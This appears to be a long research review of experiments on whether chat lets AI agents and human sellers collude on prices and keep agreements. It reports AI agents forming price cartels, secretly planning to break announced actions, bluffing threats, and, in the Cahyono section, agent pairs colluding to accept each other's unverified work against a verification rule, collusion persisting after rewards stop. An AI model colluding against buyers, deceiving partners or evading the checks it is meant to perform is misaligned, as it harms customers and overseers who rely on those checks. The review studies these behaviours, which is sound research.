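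Sellers with chat turned more of their high asks into profit towards the end, so a longer session might have narrowed the gap. Agrawal and colleagues chose 30 rounds because bids and asks sometimes had not met after 20. Sessions of more than 50 rounds stagnated once bids and asks had met.

It is also unclear whether chat lowers profit in general. In a second experiment, GPT-4.1 sellers with chat faced some buyers that ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They sold at 91.44 on average and earned 602.57, almost as much as the silent sellers in the first experiment. Changing some of the buyers therefore made nearly as much difference to profit as chat had. Sellers that ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet compromised more and sold at 88.63. The second experiment had no silent version, so its results don't isolate the effect of chat.

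### The one-lot limit

The design of the auction also weakens competition between the sellers. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, points out that no seller gains by undercutting when each can sell only one lot per round. Suppose all five buyers bid 97 and all five sellers ask 97. Each seller sells one lot and earns 17. A seller who asks 96 still sells one lot, but at 96.50, and earns 16.50. In Fonseca and Normann's experiment with students, by contrast, a seller who charged slightly less than the rest won every customer.

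The limit also makes the competitive price hard to define. At any price between 80 and 100, five sellers each want to sell one lot and five buyers each want to buy one, so supply equals demand. A price of 90 splits the gains equally, but competition does not force sellers down to it. A trade price above 90 may only mean that the sellers bargained well.

Cahyono ran five sessions of this market with GPT-6-Luna, a 2026 model. The sellers could chat, and their chief executive sent a message pressing them to keep margins high. In every session, all five sellers asked the same price as each other in each round, but after 20 rounds the trading price was above 92 in only one session and between 86.68 and 90.50 in the other four.

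Cahyono then continued each session for ten more rounds in several versions, including one without the pressure and one in which the sellers had also lost their memory and past chat. The price stayed the same in all of them. Sellers without memory read the public record of past trades and matched the price in it. A price can therefore persist in this market without anyone keeping an agreement. The pilot did not test sellers that could not chat, so it does not show what effect chat had.

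The objection is weaker while buyers' and sellers' prices are still far apart. If only two buyers are willing to pay 93, the five sellers compete for them, and a lower ask can win a sale from a rival. Some of the silent sellers' price cuts may have been this kind of competition. Others were probably concessions to buyers, but the auction's results don't distinguish the two.

A larger capacity would fix the problem. If each seller had three lots, 15 lots would be for sale but buyers would want only five, so the competitive price would be 80. With all bids at 97, a seller who cut its ask from 97 to 96 could sell three lots and earn 49.50 instead of about 17. Sellers would then have a strong reason to break an agreement, and the experiment could show whether chat helps them keep it.

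### Auctions with no silent comparison

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, published on the forum LessWrong, is the widest test of AI models in a market with chat. Three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds in a sealed-bid auction. Buyers and sellers could all message one another, and their only stated goal was to maximise profit. The prompt included instructions for sending messages but not what to use them for.

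Another model, OpenAI's o3, read the records and scored each game for illegal conduct from 0 to 10. The table gives the share of games with a score of at least 7, grouped by the company that made the sellers' model.

| Company | Share of games for each model |
|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4: 75%; Grok 3 Mini Beta: 30%; Grok 3 Beta: 19% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek R1: 71%; DeepSeek V3: 26% |
| OpenAI | o4-mini: 62%; o3: 51%; GPT-4o: 23% |
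| Alibaba | Qwen 3 235B: 57% |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3: 47% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 39% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4: 36%; Claude Sonnet 4: 32% |

Sellers in these games proposed minimum prices, took turns winning and asked each other not to undercut. The models differed widely, and those that reason at length before answering mostly scored higher. For example, DeepSeek R1, which reasons this way, scored 71%, while DeepSeek V3 scored 26%. All of the models could propose a cartel without being told to.

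The post reports no control in which the agents couldn't communicate and no comparison of prices. It therefore measures how often the agents talked about coordinating, but not whether talking made buyers pay more. In one variant, traders couldn't message others in the same role, but sellers could still message buyers, so communication was restricted rather than removed.

Results from that variant also cast doubt on the scores. One DeepSeek R1 seller told a buyer, "Bid 50. I set ask 14. Trade at 32. Undercut others." The judge gave this game 10 out of 10. But a seller who offers a buyer a deal in order to undercut rivals is competing with them, at least on price. Many kinds of coordination count as illegal under this scoring, including some that could lower prices.

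The prompt may have encouraged misconduct as well. It described each agent as purely an "execution algorithm" and said another system would handle risk checks, which gave the agents less reason to consider whether their conduct was legal.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes more recent experiments, in which swarms of the company's Claude agents produced coordination failures, collusion and sabotage. Knudsen (2026) reports in a Norwegian news article, *Testet KI-agenters «samarbeidsevner»*, that the agents colluded by cooperating on prices. Anthropic argues that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with clear inputs and outputs, but struggle with long-lived peers that have their own goals. Rival sellers are peers of that kind, so agents may still manage to coordinate on prices even if they struggle to coordinate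 on useful work.

*AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, by Tangermann, describes another case in which Claude joined a price cartel. The instruction to maximise profits at all costs could explain this as easily as the ability to communicate. Cases like these show that AI agents can form cartels, but measuring how much communication contributes would require a matching market in which the agents cannot talk.

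### When only some players have a channel

Sellers in a real market might form private groups that exclude some competitors. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, studied private groups in two four-player games. One agent was offered a private message channel, chose a partner and could use the channel only if the partner also agreed.

In the card game Liar's Bar, players put cards face down and claim that the cards match a target card, and the next player can challenge the claim. In Cleanup, players collect apples, which stop growing unless somebody cleans a polluted river. In both games an alliance can gain at the expense of the other players, much as a cartel gains at the expense of buyers, though neither game is a market.

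Ten of the twelve models accepted the channel every time, although the offer described it as secret and unfair to others. Only Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused. When a more neutral offer didn't mention unfairness, Claude accepted every time and Qwen accepted 58% of the time. When the offer raised ethical concerns, Mistral-7B and the two smallest Llama models still mostly accepted, while the other models almost always refused.

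Zeng and Rudzicz then had four small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters each, play the games with and without the channel. In Liar's Bar, allies challenged 31% of claims with a channel and 98% without one. Their average score was about 32 points per game with the channel, up from about 10 without it. About three quarters of their messages included a promise not to challenge each other.

The gains came partly at the other players' expense. On a scale where 1 means all players earn the same, equality fell from 0.74 to 0.60 in Liar's Bar and from 0.94 to 0.67 in Cleanup. These effects are larger and more consistent than those in the pricing experiments, perhaps because the allies' plan is simpler. An ally who promises not to challenge a partner has only one action to avoid, whereas sellers have to find a profitable price and resist undercutting it.

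No pricing experiment discussed here let only some of the sellers talk to each other, so the results still give little indication of how a partial cartel would affect prices. Sellers outside a cartel can undercut it and win its customers, so letting only two of four sellers talk privately could leave those two worse off.

### Does the channel itself act as a hint?

A communication channel might change prices even if the messages contain nothing useful, because a seller whose prompt includes a way to contact its rivals may infer that it should cooperate with them. Agrawal and colleagues expected capable models to interpret the channel as an "implicit nudge" to collude.

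Han and colleagues tried to keep their prompt neutral by allowing "open-ended discussions on any topic", with "Smart agents are awesome!" as an example. But they also told the agents to take the discussion into account when setting prices and to refine their conversation strategy after each round. The silent agents did not get these instructions.

Neves and Bussmann encouraged their agents more openly to discuss anything that might increase profit. Many of the messages were about raising prices gradually, judging demand and maximising profit, ideas the researchers note were already in the prompt. The prompt evidently shaped the conversations, but prices fell, so any hint it contained was not enough to raise them.

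Wu and colleagues argue that their GPT-4 agents learned to cooperate through conversation. Prices rose gradually, and they say agents following a hint would have aimed for the best collusive price from the start. This argument is weak because the agents did not know the demand formula. Even a pair determined to collude would have had to search for the best collusive price, which was 8.

A second, more informative comparison suggests that the ordinary chat prompt did not contain a strong hint to cooperate, though it may have contained a weaker one. When Wu and colleagues explicitly encouraged cooperation, the agents reached a price of 8 within about 200 rounds and their prices fluctuated less. With the ordinary prompt, they took much longer. If that prompt had already contained a strong hint, the extra encouragement should have made little difference.

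Another test is to vary the amount of talk while keeping the channel in place. Wu and colleagues did this in a game where 24 agents each picked a number, and those closest to two thirds of the average won. Each winner received the full prize, so all 24 could win by picking the same number. GPT-4 agents' choices became more alike as the number of discussion rounds rose from zero to three. Any hint the agents took from having a channel should have its effect in the first round, so the later convergence probably came from the messages. But unlike sellers, these agents had nothing to gain by breaking an agreement. Claude 3 Sonnet agents also behaved differently, with their choices moving apart again after the first round.

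Zeng and Rudzicz provide the most direct sign that a suggestion can work without messages. In one version of the games, the allies received strategic advice, such as not to challenge each other, instead of a channel. Equality fell to 0.69 in Liar's Bar, about a third of the fall with the channel, and to 0.79 in Cleanup, a little over half of the fall with the channel. In Cleanup, the advice also came five games later, so it had less time to affect the scores. But explicit advice is much stronger than anything a channel implies, so these figures probably overstate the effect of a hint.

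To separate the two explanations, an experiment needs a third group of sellers with a channel that delivers nothing. The prompt would be the same as in the chat condition, and the sellers could write messages, but no message would arrive. The auction prompt used by Agrawal and colleagues already has a line for rounds in which no messages have come in, so this control would need no new wording. The gain from talk then splits into two parts:

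gain from talk = (undelivered − silent) + (delivered − undelivered)

Suppose silent sellers charge 7.00, sellers whose messages are not delivered charge 7.20, and sellers with working chat charge 8.00. The 0.20 difference between the first two prices would measure the effect of having a channel, and the 0.80 difference between the last two would measure the effect of receiving messages.

Sellers who never get a reply might conclude that their rivals are uncooperative, which could lower their prices. Another group could therefore receive real messages from an unrelated session, so the channel looks active but the messages do not fit the market. Buscemi and colleagues used a similar control in simple games, where agents responded to each other's numbers but not to random ones.

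Such an experiment would also need many more sessions than the ten per condition that Agrawal and colleagues ran. If results varied as much as in the auction, it would need about 23 per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the observed price difference of 2.81. If the hint accounted for half of that difference, it would need about 90 for the same chance of detecting the hint's effect.

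## Whether AI agents keep the agreements they make

A message can raise prices only if the seller who reads it believes it and the seller who sent it acts on it. Both are easier to check in simple games than in pricing markets, because each player announces one of a few actions and then takes one. In these games, AI agents usually keep an agreement when they have nothing to gain by breaking it. When they do have something to gain, the same model may keep its agreements in one game and break them almost every time in another.

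### Agreements that nobody gains by breaking

In the stag hunt used in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, each of four players earns 10 points if all of them hunt the stag. Otherwise, hare hunters earn 3 and stag hunters earn nothing. A player who expects the others to keep an agreement to hunt the stag has no reason to break it. But with three others to trust, hunting the stag is the better choice only if each of them is at least about two-thirds likely to cooperate, much as in Vespa and colleagues' groups of four.

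Without messages, groups of four different models never cooperated, while groups made up of two pairs of related models cooperated 52% of the time. With one-word messages, the rates in the paper's main results are 48.3% for the mixed groups and 50% for the related pairs, but these figures are probably half the true rates. The related pairs earned the maximum 30 points in every three-round game, which is possible only if every model hunted the stag in every round, and their rate in the paper's appendix is 100%. If the same error affects both figures, the mixed groups cooperated about 97% of the time.

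The prompt may have helped, because it told agents to send a word that would help them coordinate, while the prompt in the silent condition mentioned coordination only as something that could fail.

Three OpenAI models went from 0% to 100% cooperation in another game in the same paper, where four players could put tokens into a shared pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by four and split it equally, so players got back one token for each token they put in. Again, nobody could gain by breaking an agreement to contribute.

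Messages can also raise cooperation without building trust. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), pairs of small models played four games for ten rounds each, with or without a one-sentence message before every round. Messages made both players choose the cooperative action 26 to 30 percentage points more often. But without messages, two of the four models switched actions from one round to the next more than 90% of the time, even in a game where cooperating is the better choice whatever the partner does. Across all four models, messages cut switching from 64% to 19%. Some of the extra cooperation therefore probably came from steadier play rather than from agents believing each other's promises.

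### Announcing one action and taking another

Sellers who agree to keep prices high can each gain by breaking the agreement, which makes it harder to keep. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in six games, including some in which agents can gain in this way. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, all older than today's best. Groups of five agents played ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group and then secretly chose what to do. Afterwards the agents saw everyone's choices and rated their trust in each other from 1 to 5.

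How often a model went back on what it had announced depended heavily on the game, ranging from 15% to 97% for GPT, from 0% to 62% for Claude and from 10% to 99% for Llama. Claude's 0% came from a game in which no player gains by being the only one to break an agreement.

Two of the games resemble a price agreement. In the diner's dilemma, five people split a restaurant bill equally. The expensive dish gives a diner 5 more points of enjoyment and adds 1.20 to that diner's share of the bill, so each diner does better by ordering it, whatever the others order. But if everyone orders it, each ends up with 2 points, compared with 3 if everyone orders the cheaper dish. In the public goods game, each player has five tokens and can put some into a pot, which the experimenters multiply by 1.5 and split equally. A contributor gets back only 0.30 of each token, yet everyone earns 7.50 if all contribute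 everything and 5 if nobody contributes.

| Model | Diner's dilemma: announcements broken, first and last round | Payoff in last round | Public goods: announcements broken, first and last round | Payoff in last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90%, 92% | 2.00 | 97%, 5% | 5.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100%, 21% | 2.00 | 100%, 8% | 6.07 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 96%, 98% | 3.00 | 89%, 90% | 5.21 |

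The GPT agents kept announcing the cheap dish, but all of them ordered the expensive one. They did not believe each other's promises, and gave each other an average trust score of 1.17. Claude agents did the same in the first round, then became much more honest, mostly by admitting that they would order the expensive dish rather than by ordering the cheap one. GPT agents became more honest in a similar way in the public goods game, where they stopped promising to contribute.

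Only the Claude agents in the public goods game became both more honest and more cooperative. By the last round, they had gained 43% of what full cooperation would have added, and their average trust score had risen from 1.00 to 4.19. This is the best sign in the experiment that AI agents can build a working agreement when they could gain by cheating.

In the diner's dilemma, Llama agents announced that they would order the expensive dish, then ordered the cheap one, which is the cooperative choice. They cooperated almost perfectly while breaking nearly every announcement, whereas a cheating cartel member promises to cooperate and then doesn't. The share of broken announcements is therefore a poor measure of whether a group is colluding. The experiment also didn't test agents without announcements, so it can't show whether the announcements helped any of them cooperate.

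### Planned lies and misplaced trust

When agents broke their announcements, they had usually planned privately to do so. GPT had planned nearly all of its broken announcements in the diner's dilemma. The exception was GPT in a game where one player has to volunteer for the good of the group. It had planned only 4.5% of its broken announcements in that game, and in most of the other cases it changed its mind after making the announcement.

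The procedure may have encouraged planning. The prompt required each agent to state what it would do separately from what it would say, which suggests that the two could differ. Each agent then saw its plan again just before making its final choice.

Models also break promises without appearing to plan it. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told each of nine models that it had publicly announced a certain action, then asked what it would actually do in a single round. The models departed from the announcement in about 57% of cases, mostly without acknowledging in their written reasoning that they were breaking a promise. But the researchers had chosen the announcements, so the models may not have treated them as their own promises.

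In mixed groups, agents that cooperated could earn far less than the rest of the group. A single Llama agent dining with four Claude agents earned 0.02 per round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62. With four GPT agents, it earned 0.82 and they earned 2.37. Shi and colleagues conclude that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while Claude and GPT treat them as cheap talk.

Their other results make this doubtful. In all-Llama groups, the agents ordered the cheap dish even though the others had announced the expensive one, so Llama may prefer the cheap dish whatever the others announce. When two Llama agents dined with three GPT agents, the Llama agents earned 2.85 more per round than the GPT agents. Finding out whether Llama acts on belief or habit would require changing only the announcements.

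### When people chat with GPT-5.2

People respond to what an AI agent tells them. In Anwar and Georgalos (2026), *Playing Against the Machine*, 234 people each played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the other nothing. After each round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing.

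Most participants played against GPT-5.2 and knew it was an AI. They had either no chat, one three-minute chat before each game, or a two-minute chat before every round. A fourth group played against other people, with a 40-second chat before every round.

| Partner and chat | Participant cooperated, all games | Both cooperated, games 1–3 | Both cooperated, games 5–7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 49% | 34% | 52% |
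| GPT-5.2, one chat per game | 84% | 79% | 83% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 85% | 83% | 82% |
| Another person, chat before every round | 76% | 65% | 70% |

People cooperated with GPT-5.2 from the start when chat was allowed, but learned to cooperate slowly when it wasn't. The sessions without chat took place at a different university from the other sessions with the AI, but differences between the students are unlikely to explain a 35-point gap.

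Nearly all of the increase in cooperation came from the people. GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least 89% of games whether or not it could talk, while people's first-round cooperation rose from 58% without chat to about 90% with it. Chat seems to have convinced people that GPT-5.2 would cooperate, as it usually did even without chat. Two AI agents that would both cooperate without talking would have less to gain from chat in this way.

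When people played with GPT-5.2, chatting before every round added less than one percentage point to the effect of a single chat. Anwar and Georgalos compare this with an earlier experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler, in which the same change added 11 points between pairs of people. People there could use the later chats to repair a broken agreement, but GPT-5.2 rarely broke one. When cooperation broke down in games with chat, the person had defected first in 82% of cases with one chat and 95% with chat before every round. The two experiments are not fully comparable, because in the earlier one random errors sometimes hid what players had done.

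Participants cooperated slightly more with GPT-5.2 than with another person, but the difference was only 3 points in the last three games and could easily be due to chance.

GPT-5.2 promised to cooperate in almost every chat and usually did. Its threats were less reliable. In the condition with chat before every round, speakers carried out only half of their threats to punish defection when the partner had just defected. Anwar and Georgalos describe the threats as largely bluff and attribute this to the participants, but their figure combines both speakers, and GPT-5.2 made about 97% of the threats. If the AI was bluffing, this fits Tran and Yu's finding that agents often wrote about price wars they never waged. Some of the threats may not have been bluffs, though, because an agent that forgives one defection and warns against the next would count as failing to carry out its threat.

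### Why one model behaves so differently

GPT-5.2 kept its word with people and broke it at the dinner table. One reason may be how much cheating pays, which determines the minimum weight that players must put on the next round for an agreement to last:

minimum weight = (profit from cheating − profit from cooperating) / (profit from cheating − profit after the agreement collapses)

- Prisoner's dilemma: (37 − 30) / (37 − 17) = 0.35
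- Public goods game: (11 − 7.5) / (11 − 5) = 0.58
- Diner's dilemma: (6.8 − 3) / (6.8 − 2) = 0.79

The agreement with the participants was therefore much easier to sustain than the one among diners. In Fonseca and Normann's Bertrand market, the minimum discount factor needed to sustain collusion is 0.50 for two sellers and 0.80 for five. A cartel of five sellers with identical goods therefore looks much more like the diner's dilemma, where GPT-5.2's promises could not be relied on, than the game in which it was trustworthy.

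Incentives probably don't explain everything, because GPT-5.2 also failed to cooperate in the public goods game. The other players also differed, with GPT-5.2 facing one person in the prisoner's dilemma and four AI agents in the group games. In addition, the prompts in the group games never stated explicitly that more rounds would follow, and an agent told to maximise its payoff should break its promise if there is only one round.

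Colluding on price is also harder than cooperating in these repeated games. Sellers have to find a price to agree on and may have to watch for secret discounts. Players in the games chose from a short list of options and learned after each round who had kept the agreement. High rates of cooperation in the games are therefore weak evidence that AI sellers could sustain a high price, even if they can agree on one.

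### When buyers pay for the agreement

Cooperation in these games harms nobody outside the group, so a model trained to be honest and helpful has good reason to keep an agreement to hunt the stag or order the cheap dish. With a price agreement, honesty and helpfulness conflict, because keeping a promise to a rival seller makes buyers pay more.

The experiment with assigned announcements gives some evidence that harm to others makes models less likely to break their announcements. Shi and colleagues found that models broke them 73% of the time when they could gain by it without hurting the group, and 38% of the time when the gain came at the group's expense. However, the two kinds of opportunity mostly arose in different games, so the difference may partly reflect how easy each game was to work out.

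Even if the restraint is real, it could strengthen or weaken a cartel. In these games, a broken promise hurts the other players, who correspond to rival sellers. A model that avoids hurting them would keep the price high, while one that cares more about buyers would refuse to join the cartel, or would join and then undercut it. Some models do hesitate to join. Neves and Bussmann's Gemini agents ruled out explicit collusion in their messages, and most of Zeng and Rudzicz's models refused a secret channel when the offer raised ethical concerns. Neither result shows what a model does once it has made a promise that harms buyers.

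An experiment could test this by giving two sets of agents the same payoffs and ability to chat. The experimenters would tell one set that the extra profit from cooperating comes from them, and the other that it comes from customers who pay higher prices. If agents in the second set made fewer agreements, or broke more of them, the cooperation rates in games without victims would overstate how well AI cartels hold together.

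## How often sellers talk and what remains when talk ends

When the cheapest seller takes every customer, human sellers seem to need a chat before every round to keep prices high. Lee and Hoffman (2020), in *How much you talk matters*, put people in groups of three for twenty rounds of such a market. Nobody could communicate in the first ten rounds, and every group's price fell to the level where sellers make no profit. In the last ten, members of each group could send each other instant messages, in some groups before every round and in others only before every second, third, fourth or fifth round.

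Every group of sellers tried to raise the price once they could talk. Only the groups that could talk before every round kept the price up, and their prices moved over time towards the price that would maximize their joint profit.

Groups with longer gaps between chats also had fewer chats. Over ten rounds, groups that talked every fifth round had two conversations, compared with ten for groups that talked every round. So the result could depend on the total amount of talk as well as on the gaps.

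Between chats, sellers can still punish a price cut by lowering their own prices, but they can't complain or agree to start again. Even when sellers can talk all the time, they rarely get the price back up after it falls. Fonseca and Normann's groups of four, which could chat before every round, usually kept a price of 100 from one round to the next. But once the price had dropped below 99, it returned to 100 in the next round only 9% of the time. Frequent chat may therefore work mainly by preventing the first price cut. This would fit Cooper and Kühn's idea that people keep agreements partly to avoid being told off, since a seller who cheats just before a chat has to face the others almost at once.

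### When one conversation is enough

In other markets, a single chat has kept prices up for ten rounds. In an experiment by Freitag and colleagues in Hamburg, groups of three played ten rounds in silence, chatted once for three minutes, and then set prices close to the price that maximizes their joint profit.

The usual condition for stable collusion can't explain the difference, because the minimum weight sellers must give the next round is 2/3 both in Lee and Hoffman's market and for Hamburg sellers who keep to their home markets. But cheating hurts rivals less in Hamburg. A seller that invades both rivals' markets in the most profitable way raises its profit from 1,296 to 1,944, and each rival still earns 648. In Lee and Hoffman's market, a seller that undercuts slightly can almost triple its profit, and the other two earn nothing. One lapse in that market may be enough to end an agreement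 that sellers can't discuss.

*Frequency of Interaction, Communication and Collusion* (Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, 2019) also found that one chat had a large effect, among pairs of students at Tilburg University. The frequency in the title is how often sellers could change their output, not how often they could talk. Each student played seven repeated games, each with a new partner, and some pairs chatted for two minutes before their game but not during it.

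In every period, each seller produced 3 or 4 units. Each earned 2 on average if both produced 3, and nothing if both produced 4. If only one produced 4, that seller earned 4 and the other lost 1. The sellers saw the price but not each other's output, and the price was partly random, so a low price did not prove that anyone had cheated.

The price averaged 6 if both sellers produced 3 units and 5 if one of them cheated. Its random part had a standard deviation of 1.3, so the price was 5 or lower in about 22% of periods even when nobody cheated. The average price over two periods would be that low only 14% of the time, and over three periods 9%. Waiting longer gives sellers clearer evidence of cheating, but it also gives a cheat more time to profit. Because of these two effects, collusion is in theory sustainable in this market when output stays fixed for two periods at a time, but not for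 one or three.

| Output fixed for | Cooperation without chat | Cooperation with chat | Average periods of cooperation before the first defection, with chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 28% | 70% | 2.9 |
| 2 periods | 24% | 74% | 5.9 |
| 3 periods | 23% | 66% | 3.1 |

Chat roughly tripled cooperation, including where in theory it can't last. The predicted peak at two periods appeared only among pairs that could chat, and it was small compared with the effect of chat. Cooperation declined as the students gained experience from one game to the next, but only among pairs that couldn't chat.

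The agreements were still fragile. Games were expected to last 10 to 12 periods, but the first defection came after three to six on average. These averages include pairs that never cooperated, counted as zero, and games that ended before anyone defected, so agreements that got started probably lasted longer. Sellers who had chatted were more likely to cooperate again after defecting, which helps explain why the overall rate stayed near 70%.

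Some pairs used the chat to settle in advance what they would otherwise have had to discuss later. One student asked for leniency by writing, "if you get a loss its the shock not me." Such requests appeared in 18.5% of chats when output could change every period and in 4.8% when it stayed fixed for three. Hasty punishment is the main danger when output can change every period. Pairs that discussed leniency cooperated for longer when output stayed fixed for one or two periods. Promises were also associated with longer cooperation, but threats had no clear link to it.

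Cooper and Kühn found nearly the opposite. Threats reduced cheating, while promises had no clear effect on the people who received them. Their sellers could see exactly who had cheated. When a low price could result from bad luck rather than cheating, a seller who carries out a threat may punish an honest partner. But the sellers in Bigoni and colleagues' study chose what to write, so the messages may also reflect how willing each pair already was to cooperate.

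### Frequency of talk among AI sellers

Lee (2026), one of the two researchers behind the three-seller experiment, repeated it with AI agents and published the complete records of 240 groups of three sellers in *Bertrand_AI*. The groups covered six conditions that differed in how often the agents could chat. In each condition, 20 groups mixed Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and another 20 used three separate copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

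The dataset contains 7,200 group-rounds, at 30 rounds per group, and 21,600 observations of individual agents. For every round it records the three prices, the profits, all messages and each agent's one-sentence reason for its price. The human experiment had five frequencies of chat, and the AI experiment had six. Lee's description does not list the six, but the extra one may be silence throughout.

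The description gives no results, and no paper reporting them appears to be available. The description also dates the runs to March and April 2025. That can't be right for the mixed groups, because Epoch AI's page *Claude Sonnet 4.6* says Anthropic released that model on February 17, 2026. Lee published the dataset on May 8, 2026, so the runs may have taken place in March and April 2026.

An analysis of these records could show whether AI sellers also need to talk before every round. It would be weaker evidence on whether mixing models matters, because every single-model group uses Gemini. A difference between single-model and mixed groups could therefore come from how Gemini sets prices.

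For now, the best evidence on frequency comes from Anwar and Georgalos's prisoner's dilemma, where chatting with GPT-5.2 before every round had almost no more effect than chatting once per game. AI sellers with identical goods have much more to gain by cheating than the players in that game, so regular chat might have a larger effect on them.

### Prices after the chat closes

Human sellers who have talked regularly can keep prices high for some time after talk ends. In Fonseca and Normann's experiment, six groups of four sellers could chat for the first 29 rounds and then played 24 rounds without chat. Their average price fell from 89.0 with chat to 67.0 without it. Groups of four that started without chat sold at 6.0 before they could talk.

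This is hysteresis, meaning that prices stay high after sellers lose the chat that helped raise them. Practice can't explain it, because the groups of four that never talked sold at only 5.7 in the second half. The groups that had talked kept almost three quarters of the gain, and one sold at higher prices in silence than it had with chat.

Groups varied widely around the average. The standard deviation of 33.8 and p-value of 0.055 are consistent with five of the six groups staying far above the silent groups and one falling to almost nothing. Prices also drifted down during the silent rounds, which they had not done while the chat was open. The experiment ended too early to show whether they would have reached the competitive level.

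Similar effects appear in other experiments. Fonseca and Normann describe a study by Isaac and Walker in which people contributed more to a public good after talking face to face, and kept contributing when they could no longer talk. In *Endogenous cartel formation* (Fonseca and Normann, 2014), sellers chose whether to open the chat, and prices again stayed high after their cartels ended. Groups of four formed more cartels than pairs, as the earlier experiment had suggested they would.

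Chowdhury and Crede (2020), in *Post-cartel tacit collusion*, found that sellers kept colluding without talking after a cartel ended, whether or not the cartel had risked a fine and whether or not members could report it in return for leniency. They attribute this to the fact that sellers tend to stay near the price they have been charging, and that they learned during the cartel how their partners behave. Collusion after the cartel was therefore stronger where the cartel had worked well.

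If prices stay high after a cartel breaks up, the cartel can look less harmful than it was. Courts may estimate the damage by comparing the cartel's price with the price after the breakup. In Fonseca and Normann's market, that comparison gives an overcharge of 22 (89.0 − 67.0). Measured against the price charged by sellers who never talked, the overcharge was about 83, so a court using the later price would find only about a quarter of it. Chowdhury and Crede also found that collusion after a cartel ends makes estimated overcharges too low.

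Real firms have a further reason to keep prices up. Fonseca and Normann cite Harrington's argument that a former cartel can reduce the damages it owes by not letting its price fall. The students in their experiment faced no damages, but their prices still stayed high.

### Why rare chat fails and long cartels leave a mark

Lee and Hoffman's groups lost their high prices during gaps of one to four silent rounds, while most of Fonseca and Normann's groups seem to have kept theirs through 24 silent rounds. The most likely reason is that Fonseca and Normann's sellers had seen more evidence, before the silence began, that the others would keep their word. They had watched each other for 29 rounds, and anyone could have cheated in each one. In Lee and Hoffman's groups with rare chats, the first gap came after one conversation and a single round at the new price.

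Chowdhury and Crede found that success in the cartel and knowledge of partners predict what happens afterwards, which supports this explanation. The explanation also fits how talk raises confidence in a partner. Talk can create that confidence quickly, but sellers probably need experience for it to last once they stop talking.

The groups' histories before the first chat also differed. Lee and Hoffman's sellers had just spent ten rounds undercutting each other down to zero profit, while Fonseca and Normann's six groups talked from the start. A history of price cutting does not stop regular chat from working. Fonseca and Normann's groups of four that started without chat did not do clearly worse once they had it than the groups that talked first. But such a history might make sellers quicker to suspect each other when they can't talk.

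Varying only how many rounds sellers talk before chat ends would distinguish between these explanations. If experience is what matters, high prices should fall much sooner after chat ends in groups that talked for two rounds than in groups that talked for twenty, whatever happened before the first chat.

### AI pairs that keep breaking a rule

The main experiment in Cahyono's *Sticky Collusion* tests whether collusion between AI agents outlasts its original cause. The agents check each other's work rather than set prices. Cahyono took the task from *Emergent collusion in long-horizon LLM agent interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026), in which agents from ten models colluded in 94% of runs.

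In each episode, two agents test different pieces of computer code and record whether they find a bug. They exchange short messages about their work, and then each accepts or rejects the other's result. By rule, an agent may accept only if it has received the other's complete log. The logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters and each message can hold only 200, so an agent that follows the rule has to reject. But an agent earns 10 points when its verdict on the other's work is right, so accepting usually earns more points than rejecting. Cahyono counts an episode as collusive when both agents accept.

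New agents usually reject each other's summaries at first, but after several episodes with the reward, many pairs start to accept them. Once both agents in a pair had accepted twice, Cahyono saved the pair's history and continued from that point under different conditions. There were 15 histories for each of three models. The table shows how often both agents accepted afterwards.

| Change after collusion had formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
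|---|---|---|---|
| None (reward continues) | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward continues, with a 10-point penalty for accepting without the log | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, one agent replaced | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

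Stopping the reward had little effect on collusion in two of the three models, even when the agents knew about it. Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded, so agents needed the reward to start colluding but not to continue. But the result depends partly on the task. In a small test where GPT-6-Luna agents searched databases instead of checking code, collusion fell to 1 episode in 25 when they were told that the reward had stopped.

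Replacing one agent ended collusion because the newcomer refused to take part, but the remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 73% of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini. If the reward continued, the newcomer often learned to accept unverified work too. Collusion returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. Collusion returned in every DeepSeek run, even when both agents were new. When the newcomer was a different model, collusion still returned in 69 of 90 runs.

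Cahyono contrasts this with Q-learning programs, which learn strategies fitted to one rival and stop colluding when they meet another. These language models had learned that a summary was good enough, a lesson they could apply to any partner.

### What the agents remember

Deleting only part of the agents' memory often left collusion in place. When Cahyono removed the past chat after the reward had stopped, collusion fell to 0% for GPT-6-Luna and 45% for Gemini, but stayed at 100% for DeepSeek.

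Collusion was more persistent when agents had explicitly agreed to it. Five of the Gemini pairs had openly agreed to accept each other's work, and they still colluded in 96% of episodes after losing the chat. The ten pairs that had drifted into collusion without an agreement colluded in only 22%. The agreements probably outlasted the chat record because the agents had repeated them elsewhere, for example in the reasons they gave for their verdicts.

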